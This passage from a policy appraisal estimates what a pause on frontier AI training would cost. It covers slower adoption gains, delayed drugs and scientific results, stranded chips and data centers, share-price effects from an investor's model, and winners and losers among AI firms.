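where a₀ is the level at the start. The Census figures give a rough value for k. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026 the share of businesses not using AI fell from 82.7 to 75.4 percent, a rate of about 10 percent a year. This assumes that every business will use AI eventually. If only 60 percent ever will, the same figures imply that firms close 19 percent of the gap each year. Over two years the difference hardly matters: starting from 25 percent, use reaches 39 percent in one case and 37 percent in the other.

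The value of full use, V, is harder to estimate. Anthropic had Claude estimate how much time it saves on people's tasks, and calculated that existing models could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* reports that this calculation assumes everyone adopts AI and AI doesn't improve, which in effect makes it a forecast for a halt. Anthropic later accounted for the tasks at which Claude fails and lowered the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, or less if other tasks slow the work (The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*). An AI company relying on its own model's judgment is not a neutral source, but its models have also improved since then.

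One extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years makes output about 10 percent higher, so let V be 10 percent. If a is 25 percent at the start, existing AI already adds 2.5 percent to output. With k at 10 percent, use rises to 32.5 percent after one year of the halt and to about 39 percent after two. Average use is about 29 percent in the first year and 36 percent in the second, so existing AI delivers 2.9 and then 3.6 percent of a year's output, or 6.5 percent in total. Of that total, 5 points would have come even if no firm had increased its use, and 1.5 points come from wider use during the halt.

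To find the loss, suppose that new models would have raised V by 3 points a year (an invented figure), from 10 to 16 percent over the two years. With the same growth in use, AI would have delivered 8.5 percent of a year's output over that period. The halt would therefore cost 2 percent of a year's output, and about three quarters of the benefit would remain.

This calculation assumes that firms adopt AI equally fast with and without new models, but better models may speed up adoption. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of the coding tool Cursor in which users sent 44 percent more messages a week to AI agents after new models appeared in late 2025. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5. But a halt could also speed up adoption. A manufacturer that expects much better AI next year has a reason to wait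 before it redesigns its factory, and a halt would remove that reason. The table shows the results if k is 15 percent instead of 10 in one of the two worlds. Benefits and losses are percentages of one year's output, added up over two years.

| Assumption about adoption | k without a halt | k during a halt | Benefit without a halt | Benefit during a halt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models make no difference | 10% | 10% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
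| New models speed it up | 15% | 10% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Firms stop waiting during a halt | 10% | 15% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

3.0 percent is a better guess than 1.3 percent because some data supports the case in which new models speed up adoption, while the case for waiting rests mostly on reasoning. The loss would also continue after the two years, until developers caught up.

### Would growth nearly stop or pass 5 percent?

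Some opponents of a pause argue that halting AI would eventually halt nearly all growth. In simple growth models, AI that can replace human labor makes the economy grow at least ten times as fast. If growth rose from 2 to 20 percent a year, AI would account for nine tenths of it.

The cost of a halt on training depends on how good AI already is when the halt begins. Such a halt is like a ban on better generators that leaves everyone free to build more of the existing kind. In 1880, that ban would still have been very costly, because nobody could yet send power far from where they generated it.

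In the growth models behind the argument, firms could keep adding chips, power plants and copies of AI workers even if the software stayed the same. If existing AI could already replace most labor, growth would stay high during a halt on training, and only a limit on chips or inference would bring it down. If existing AI were far from that point, it would be contributing little to growth, and a short halt would forgo little while it lasted. The argument is strongest for a halt that begins when existing AI falls just short of replacing most labor and the next generation would do it. Such a halt would forgo most of the growth that would otherwise occur during it.

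Others claim that growth would rise well above 5 percent a year even if AI stayed at its 2027 level, because engineers would keep adapting it to uses such as robots. In the example above, wider use adds 0.75 points to growth in the first year of a freeze and less each year after, as the gap closes. To lift US growth from 2 to 5 percent, full use of existing AI would have to add 40 percent to output, four times as much as in the example.

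Robots might make up some of the difference. Supporters of the claim expect robots to take over at least 10 percent of manual labor by 2030 even if a pause begins by 2027. These supporters think the remaining problems are ordinary engineering, such as deciding which designs to mass-produce. Suppose manual workers earn half of all wages, wages are 60 percent of output, and the robots cost nothing to run. Replacing a tenth of manual labor then adds 3 percent to output, or 1 percentage point a year over three years. US growth would still be below 4 percent. The cost of real robots would reduce the gain, although a boom in building them could raise measured GDP for a while.

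Skeptics doubt that robots will replace so much labor by 2030, with or without a pause. They add that a pause enforced by restricting chips would also slow robotics, because developers train robots partly in simulations that need a lot of compute. The same additions would raise world growth from about 3 percent to nearly 5 percent, but only if the rest of the world adopted AI and robots as fast as the United States. Such fast adoption is unlikely where wages are low, because a robot has to cost less than the worker it replaces.

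## Estimating delayed medical and scientific benefits

A limit that delays new medicines leads to more deaths as well as lost output. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. If medicine built on frontier AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of these deaths, a limit that delays every stage of progress by a year would result in about 620,000 deaths that the medicine would have prevented.

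These deaths are spread over the years after the limit when the new treatments would have been coming into use, and they add up to one year of the full benefit.

More generally, the number of lives lost is

62 million × p × f × d,

where p is the share of deaths that AI-based medicine would in time prevent, f is the fraction of that benefit that depends on frontier models nobody has trained yet, and d is the number of years by which treatments reach patients late. If p is 5 percent and both f and d are 1, the loss is 3.1 million lives. If half the benefit would come from existing models and narrow tools, and treatments arrive only six months late, the loss is 775,000.

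An appraiser should count years of life gained as well as lives saved, because a drug that gives an 85-year-old two more years and a vaccine that gives a child seventy more would each count as one life saved. These benefits partly overlap with the growth estimates. GDP already includes sales of new drugs and the work of people who stay healthy, though it doesn't include the value people place on being alive.

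### When a later discovery means a later treatment

A new drug begins with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Researchers design a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then check its safety in a small group of people, Phase 2 trials give the first real evidence of whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 trials try to confirm the benefit in a large group. After a regulator reviews the results, a manufacturer has to make the drug and clinics have to deliver it.

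Slow trials don't by themselves reduce the loss from designing a drug later. If trials take ten years, delaying a drug's design from 2028 to 2029 delays its arrival to patients from 2038 to 2039. The deaths caused by the delay come a decade after the delay itself.

The delay is shorter if researchers can make progress without the new model. Suppose designing a drug takes four and a half years with existing tools and one and a half with the next model. If that model arrives a year late, researchers can use the existing tools to do the first two ninths of the job during that year. The new model would have needed four months for that part, so they finish eight months late rather than twelve.

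Limits on frontier AI delay fewer medical benefits when clinical trials are the bottleneck. If hospitals have the staff and patients to test 100 new drugs a year, and laboratories already offer them 150 good candidates, a better model that raises the number to 300 mostly makes the queue longer. Without that model, hospitals still test 100 drugs, and patients lose only what they would have gained from a better choice of candidates.

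Delivering treatments can matter even more. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics cure most patients who get them. A new drug would do little for people who can't get the old ones, so an appraiser should leave their deaths out of p unless AI would also improve delivery.

### The steps that AI has shortened

AI has mainly sped up the design of molecules. Insilico Medicine, which develops drugs with AI, reports taking about 18 months to get from choosing a target to a candidate ready for safety tests, according to a skeptical opinion piece (Santoro, 2026). The same work traditionally took four to six years.

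The three phases of clinical trials for cancer drugs average 10.8 years, and fewer than 5 percent of candidates get through all of them, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Some of this time would remain even with better software. Generate Biomedicines (2026), for example, is testing an antibody it engineered with AI in two Phase 3 trials for severe asthma. Each patient has to take part for a year because the trials count asthma attacks over 52 weeks.

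Drug companies also use AI for paperwork. Merck reports that the first draft of a trial report now takes 80 hours instead of 180. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects such claims and notes that nobody has independently replicated any of them. A complete report takes an average of 83 days after the trial's data are final, so even instant reports would save less than three months per trial.

A government that supports a limit on AI could also recover some of the lost time by speeding up drug reviews. In a pilot program for very fast reviews, the US Food and Drug Administration approved two cancer drug applications 44 and 55 days after receiving them, according to BioWorld's *Viridian sinks on top-line phase III elegrobart data in TED*. Both applications were supplements to earlier approvals, which makes them easier cases than a new drug.

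### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

*Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 AI-generated molecules had finished Phase 1 trials by the end of 2023, and 21 of them had succeeded. The usual Phase 1 success rate is 40 to 65 percent. In Phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, which is no better than normal, but this figure is based on fewer drugs.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the contrast to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly shows whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI has become good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 shows whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease, so a well-designed molecule still fails if its designers chose the wrong target.

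Even the Phase 1 result may overstate AI's benefit. Researchers cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* say that most of the AI programs worked on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the data came from the companies themselves, and that "AI-discovered" could mean anything from some help with the first step to AI running the whole design process. An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, found that AI-discovered compounds moved through trials at about the same rate as others.

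The Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI roughly doubles a molecule's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. Santoro points out that the whole gain comes from Phase 1, where a study costs about $4 million on average, against $13 million for Phase 2 and $20 million or much more for Phase 3. More drugs would therefore reach patients only if companies also paid for more Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials.

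According to Santoro, no AI-discovered drug had won approval as of mid-2026. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), by the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, cites a conference paper that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1. The most promising result is for Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 71-patient Phase 2 trial, patients on higher doses had better lung function. Other companies did worse. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's leading drug showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped a cancer program after a competitor's data cast doubt on the approach.

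This record gives no reason to expect AI-designed drugs to greatly reduce deaths within a few years. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because AI might learn to choose better targets, which Santoro considers an open question.

### The scientific claims of 2026

In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a finding from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one such enzyme sits beside a repeating stretch of DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody knows yet what the new system does.

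Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already found the enzyme system that Anthropic says Claude spotted. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says he put drafts of his dissertation and other unpublished material into his private Claude account. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took the work. He thinks his material may have reached the model in training, but that it's more likely Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the announcement suggests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that a Stanford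 team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

Estimating the cost of a delay requires knowing how much sooner AI makes a discovery than people would have. If Mestre is right, the difference in this case is close to zero, whoever deserves the credit. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, makes a broader case for AI. DNA databases double every four years, faster than experts can inspect them, so some oddities could go unnoticed for a long time. That is plausible, but noticing an oddity is an early step towards a treatment. Researchers first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment in 2023.

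Mathematics doesn't have to wait for clinical trials. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems or groups of related problems out of about 4,000 that it had posed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has translated about 42 percent of the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Such a check doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

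Most of the results still lack independent confirmation. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

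If many of the proofs hold up, a halt on frontier training would delay real progress in mathematics, where a model's proof only has to be checked before it counts as a result. There is no good way yet to convert proofs into lives saved or income, so an appraiser can list them as a benefit without estimating their value.

### General models and narrow tools

A limit on frontier models would have stopped almost none of the drug development described above. Rentosertib entered Phase 1 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes the specialized software that designed it. The designs of the 24 molecules that had finished Phase 1 by the end of 2023 must also predate today's general-purpose models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, likewise works well because of a narrow collection of data that scientists built up over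 decades.

So f is probably small for the medicines of the next ten years. Many are already in trials or will come from narrow tools, which most proposed limits would not restrict. Existing general models would also remain available during a halt, so biologists could use them to repeat a search like Anthropic's in other databases.

For later medicines, f could be much larger. Choosing a drug target means combining evidence from genetics, cell biology and patient records, and a general model that can read all of it and plan experiments might do this better than any narrow tool. General models and narrow tools are also merging. Generate Biomedicines reports that research guided by AI agents improved parts of the engineered immune cells used against cancer, though only in preclinical studies. The company is now working with Anthropic. Products such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind combine a large language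 model with scientific data.

This makes an exemption for science harder to write. If the rule exempts models by purpose, a developer could describe its next general model as a research tool. An exemption for models below a set amount of training compute is easier to enforce and would cover most narrow tools, but not a successor to GPT-Rosalind. Some small biological models also need their own safeguards, because a model that helps design a useful virus could help design a harmful one.

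### Are the promised cures too speculative to count?

Opponents of a delay argue that it would gravely harm people alive now. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die in the meantime. In his example, people have an average of 40 years left to live. They would have about 1,400 years left if superintelligence made it possible to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent.

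The largest estimates of the harm from delay depend almost entirely on a cure for aging. If a cure would give 62 million people a year another 1,400 years each, a one-year delay would lose 87 billion years of life. If ordinary medical advances would instead give 620,000 people another ten years each, the loss would be 6.2 million years, about 14,000 times less.

Critics reply that such cures are speculative. AI has not yet improved drugs' success rate in Phase 2 trials, and nobody has shown that medicine can stop aging.

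An uncertain benefit still has an expected value. If there is a 5 percent chance that frontier AI would in time prevent 20 percent of deaths, the expected share is 1 percent, and a year's delay would result in an expected 620,000 additional deaths. The catastrophe that supporters of a limit fear has never happened either, so an appraiser who ignores cures because they are unproven would have to ignore that risk too.

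There is good reason to include potential cures from advanced AI in the estimate, but only at a realistic probability. AI that could end aging would also be among the most dangerous to build, so the estimate should count its cures only in scenarios where it doesn't cause a catastrophe first. Ordinary research might also find some of these cures. For those, the loss from delay is limited to the lives lost between the date AI would have found the cure and the date ordinary research does.

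Some people also dispute whether a delay harms patients or only fails to help them. Opponents of limits compare a government that blocks a cure to someone who forcibly keeps a surgeon from operating. Supporters say that the disease causes the deaths, and that nobody is entitled to a discovery that doesn't exist yet. The answer affects who is to blame but doesn't change the number of deaths.

### Harms that a limit would also postpone

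More capable models would also help people who want to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen or shutting down a hospital's computers. A delay also postpones the deaths this would cause, and an appraiser should subtract them from the lives lost to the delay.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the next generation of models would add 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 50,000 expected deaths a year. If the danger would last indefinitely, a one-year delay would prevent 50,000 expected deaths, reducing a medical loss of 620,000 lives to a net loss of 570,000.

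If the danger would last only three years, until better vaccines and security software were in place, a delay might only move those three years to a later date. The delay would then save lives only if defenders used the extra time to prepare. It could lead to more deaths if the defenses depended on the postponed models. A halt on training also does nothing to reduce misuse of existing models.

Attacks that could kill most of humanity belong in the estimate of catastrophic risk. An appraiser who also subtracted them here would count the same lives twice in the limit's favor.

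## Estimating losses on data centers, chips and power

A limit on training lowers the value of equipment that companies bought for training. Economists call a durable investment that loses value early a stranded asset. The size of the loss depends on what else the owner can do with the asset, and the options are very different for a chip, a building and a 20-year power contract.

### What could become stranded

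Chips are the largest item. Computer gear makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). Even without a limit, chips lose value fastest because better ones keep coming out. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over about five or six years.

A chip bought for training can usually run finished models instead, so most chips would stay in use under a limit that does not restrict inference. Reuse may become harder as training and inference chips diverge in design. Google now makes a separate chip for each, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). If a limit also restricted inference, the chips would lose most of their remaining value.

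Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections can last for decades, and another data center operator can take them over. A working grid connection may keep its full value where other companies are waiting for one.

Unlike data centers and chips, power contracts are promises to pay. A developer that has agreed to buy electricity for 20 years still owes the money if it needs less power, and it loses the difference between the contract price and the resale price. Society loses much less, because either someone else uses the electricity or the power plant burns less fuel. The larger danger is that utilities build plants and lines for demand that never arrives. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expected data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Much of the equipment for that growth doesn't exist yet,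 so its backers could still cancel it.

Chip factories could partly switch to other products. Memory makers can't keep up with demand from AI. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling for decades. If AI companies bought less memory, laptop makers would buy some of the surplus. Production lines that only assemble large AI chips have fewer other uses.

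### How much companies spend, and where the money comes from

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend at least $640 billion that year on data centers and other capital. The planned total was about $725 billion after first-quarter earnings (劉 2026, *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*) and $720 to $740 billion by late October (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans since the spring, but Microsoft had cut its plan from $190 billion to $170 billion, partly because suppliers were late delivering data center capacity. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

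The companies used to pay for most of this out of their profits. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, has fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027.

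Smaller companies build data centers and lease them out. One of them, Hut 8, signed a $7.2 billion lease with a frontier developer around the end of November, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Computing companies also invest in AI laboratories that commit to buying their services, so some of the industry's money returns to the companies that invested it.

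A limit on training affects only part of this equipment. To estimate how much, an appraiser needs to know how each company divides its computing between training and inference. A frontier laboratory uses a lot of compute for training and experiments. A cloud company rents most of its chips to customers, though some of those customers are laboratories training models. Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October that demand still exceeded supply, which suggests that other customers would use chips freed from training. But part of that demand comes from training and would disappear under the limit.

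### What the building boom adds to GDP

President Trump and his advisers have treated the boom's contribution to growth as a reason not to regulate AI. The Spokesman-Review reports that estimates of that contribution for 2025 range from zero to 92 percent of US growth. Most of the disagreement is about imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP stays the same.

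Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, finds that technology investment accounted for half of US growth over the year to mid-2026 if one ignores imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), subtracts imports and finds that AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the previous quarter, AI investment contributed only 0.14 points, because imports canceled most of a gross contribution of 0.75 points. The research firm Capital Economics estimates that AI investment contributed about 0.3 points to growth in 2025 and expects much the same for 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026).

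Estimating the effect of a limit requires knowing how much GDP would fall if AI spending fell. Capital Economics estimates that a 10 percent drop in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off yearly growth. Suppose training accounts for 30 percent of AI spending (an invented share) and a pause cuts training spending by 90 percent. AI spending would then drop by 27 percent, and growth would fall by about 0.3 percentage points for a year.

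Even that overstates the social cost, because the electricians and engineers who would have built data centers can build something else. The National Memo opinion piece argues that AI already takes construction workers away from other projects, and that investment in other kinds of buildings has been falling since the start of 2025. If so, many of these workers would find new jobs quickly. Society would lose what they could have produced while looking.

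### A write-down with numbers

Suppose a company spends $4 billion on a training cluster, with $3 billion going to chips and other gear with a service life of five years, and $1 billion to the building and its power supply. After one year, a limit bars the company from using the cluster for training. The gear has lost a fifth of its value on the company's books, so $2.4 billion remains. For simplicity, assume that the gear would also have been worth $2.4 billion if it could still be used for training, and that the building keeps its value.

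If the owner sells the equipment for $1.2 billion, half its book value, it has to write down the other $1.2 billion. But if the buyers use the chips to run existing models, and this is worth $1.8 billion to them and their customers, society loses only $0.6 billion. The other $0.6 billion of the write-down is a transfer from the seller to the buyers and their customers.

| Resale price, as a share of book value | Sale proceeds | Write-down | Social loss | Transfer to new users |
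|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $0 |
| 50% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 25% | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

The table holds the equipment's value to new users fixed, but that value would probably fall along with the price. The first chips to leave training would go to customers who badly need capacity, but if thousands of clusters switched to other uses at once, the last chips would go to customers who hardly need them. If the equipment in this example were worth only $1.2 billion to its new users, the social loss would double to $1.2 billion.

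The growth estimate probably already includes most of the social loss, because the chips' extra value in training comes from the output that new models would add. The costs of converting the cluster, including any months when the hardware sits idle, are additional.

The same method gives a rough total for the industry. Suppose three-quarters of the four companies' $730 billion went to equipment that lasts five years, so that about $440 billion of its value remains after a year. If 30 percent of that equipment is for training, and the training equipment loses half its value, the write-down is about $66 billion. If the training share is 60 percent, the write-down is about $130 billion. Equipment from earlier years and other companies would add to this. These amounts are small compared with the changes in share prices. Alphabet alone lost $500 billion of market value in one day in October after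 disappointing earnings.

### A model of a two-year pause

A model published by a private investor in May 2026 gives the most explicit estimate of how share prices would react. In the model, an international agency restricts large data centers for two years from the start of 2028. During that time, spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. Afterwards, they improve at half the speed they would have without regulation.

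In the model, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 percent and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. The model divides the market into five groups, including "hyperscalers", which are companies that run very large data centers, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

| Group | Assumed value before the pause | Fall at once | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
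| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Makers of AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |

The investor attributes part of the first fall to panic, assuming that markets briefly overreact and that some shareholders who bought with borrowed money have to sell. He expects interest rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without AI regulation, because fast growth raises the demand for capital. The lower rates also help the recovery by making the future profits of companies outside AI worth more today.

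He also reran the model with different assumptions, changing one at a time. These are the immediate falls:

| Assumption | Range tried | Fall in S&P 500 | Fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | low to high | 22.5–31.8% | 26.8–40.4% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training | 25% to 80% | 22.2–31.2% | 26.3–38.9% |
| Speed of progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5–30.3% | 29.5–37.7% |
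| Yearly growth in available compute | 40% to 80% | 24.1–30.8% | 29.0–38.4% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5–29.6% | 33.7–36.7% |
| How many easy uses of AI remain | few to many | 27.1–28.4% | 33.2–34.9% |

The S&P 500 falls by 18.9 percent when the first two assumptions are both at their low values and by 35.9 percent when both are at their high values.

In the model, a four-year pause does hardly more damage than a one-year pause, mainly because AI progress never returns to full speed afterward. A two-year pause lowers AI revenue by about $1.8 trillion while it lasts and by about $540 trillion from 2030 to 2040. More than 99 percent of the lost revenue therefore comes after the pause, and much of it is due to the slower progress that the investor assumes would follow.

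The length of the pause would matter a lot if AI revenue only stayed flat during it and then grew as it would have otherwise. Under the model's forecast, revenue in 2040 would then be 29 percent lower after a one-year pause, 50 percent lower after two years and 76 percent lower after four. So the 27.8 percent applies to a pause followed by lasting regulation and should not be used as the cost of the two years alone.

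The model also assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30 percent a year by 2040. The investor presents this as what markets would expect in 2028 rather than as his own forecast. Surveyed economists expected only 3.5 percent by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. None of his published variations of the model uses an ordinary growth rate. If investors in 2028 expected much less growth from AI, a pause would lower share prices by less.

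AI revenue is forecast to reach $200 trillion in 2040 if there is no pause. If the world economy kept growing at 3 percent a year, its entire output in 2040 would be less than that at today's prices. The revenue forecast is therefore plausible only if the forecast of faster economic growth also proves roughly right.

The model's "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the market value of AI companies can't be right, because the same output values the whole market at $72 trillion and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The $840 trillion is 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, which the model puts at $112 trillion. The model seems to have multiplied a sum that already covers many years by a ratio of share prices to one year's revenue. If a fifth of the lost revenue would have been profit, that profit would be worth about $22 trillion today, close to the model's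 $20 trillion fall in the market. The percentage falls don't seem to depend on the faulty figure, but the error is a reason to be careful with the other results.

The investor owns shares in AI companies and built the model partly out of concern for them. He also expects to support a pause by the time one is politically feasible, so it isn't obvious which way his interests would bias the result.

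A sell-off on November 20, 2026 gives a weak test of the model. Investors had begun to doubt AI spending, and voters had just elected candidates who want to slow data center construction. Chip shares fell by 10.7 percent that day and the S&P 500 by 3.7 percent, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*. As the model predicts, chipmakers fell more than the market as a whole. But CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) reports that most shares outside technology rose, whereas the model predicts an initial fall of 12 percent. A scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also contributed to the sell-off, which weakens the test.

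### Household spending, pensions and credit

A fall in share prices mostly reflects lost income that the appraisal has already counted. It does further damage if it makes households spend less or lenders refuse credit.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics estimates that rising share prices are adding about 0.5 percent to US growth in 2026, because wealthier households spend some of their gains. He told CBS News that a 20 percent fall in the S&P 500 would instead subtract 0.5 percent from growth, for a total loss of 1 percent of GDP. If the loss scales proportionally, a 27.8 percent fall would cost about 1.4 percent of GDP, or roughly $430 billion. The central bank could offset part of this by cutting interest rates, and the effect would fade as people adjusted.

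Pension savers are exposed to AI losses through index funds, which hold every company in an index in proportion to its market value. Seven technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, so people can have a lot of money in AI without choosing to. If its other investments kept their value, a pension fund with 60 percent of its money in the index would lose about 17 percent of its value at once under the investor's model, and would still be down about 11 percent after a year. Unlike younger savers, people about to retire may have to sell before the market recovers.

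Lenders to the biggest technology companies are fairly safe, because those companies earn large profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. Lenders to data center developers face more risk. If a developer's only tenant is an AI laboratory that can no longer train models or raise money, the tenant may stop paying rent and the developer may default. The local utility could then recover the cost of new power lines from its other customers, which would transfer part of the loss to households.

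Circular financing could spread the damage. A study by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements, summarized by Brookings, finds that such deals speed up building but also pass financial trouble from one firm to another in a downturn. Firms may have to sell specialized hardware at very low prices, which reduces what other firms can borrow against similar hardware. The losses from these low prices are mostly transfers, as in the cluster example. Society loses when lenders become so cautious that they turn away sound businesses unrelated to AI.

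A government could reduce this risk by announcing the limit well in advance, so that developers and lenders can avoid signing contracts that depend on new training. But advance notice would give laboratories a reason to rush through large training runs before the limit took effect.

### If the boom ends without a limit

All of these estimates compare the limit with a world in which AI investment keeps growing, which may not happen. Even without a global limit, Nvidia's shares had fallen about 34 percent from their October record by December 1, and the S&P 500 was at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times.

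Capital Economics calculates that major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify continued investment at the current level. It considers this very unlikely and expects construction to slow. The investor's model projects AI revenue of $3.8 trillion by 2030 without a pause, though it may count revenue more broadly.

Wang and Chen concluded in May that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They considered the biggest suppliers of AI infrastructure well supported by revenue and profits. They saw more signs of a bubble in privately owned laboratories, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data center projects. An appraiser should therefore set a separate baseline for each group rather than assume the whole industry will boom or collapse.

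Suppose a limit would cause a group of AI shares to fall by 60 percent, but there is a 40 percent chance that a bubble would have burst anyway and caused them to fall by 50 percent. The limit is responsible for only 10 percentage points of the fall if the bubble would have burst, and for all 60 if it would not. The expected fall due to the limit is therefore 40 points, a third less than the full 60.

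A limit could also prevent some waste. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, firms invest early to get ahead of their rivals, which pushes investment to about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if lower prices do little to raise demand for AI services. If 1.5 is right, a third of the four companies' planned 2026 spending, about $240 billion, would go to capacity that isn't worth its cost to society. A limit can save only money that companies haven't spent yet, and a limit on training would reduce the waste only to the extent that the race to train better models causes it.

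A crash would also slow frontier training even without a limit, because laboratories would struggle to pay for the next generation of models. A limit that began after a crash would delay less growth and fewer cures than one that began during the boom. It would also prevent less risk, so an appraiser who assumes a crash when estimating the limit's costs has to assume one when estimating its benefits.

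## Working out which firms gain and lose

A training cap would shift income between AI companies, and between them and their customers. The effect on the leading laboratories is the hardest to predict, because a cap would lower their costs but they could also lose their lead.

### Savings and lost leads

A frontier model normally earns most of its money within months. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which describes Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. A laboratory therefore has to keep paying for new models to keep its customers. If a cap stopped everyone's next model, the best existing models would stay the best for longer. Their owners would save most of their training costs and have less reason to cut prices.

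But a cap also gives the leaders' competitors time to catch up. Yeni Safak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are only about four months behind closed ones. If competitors could keep improving while the leaders could not, much of the lead could disappear in about four months, and prices would fall.

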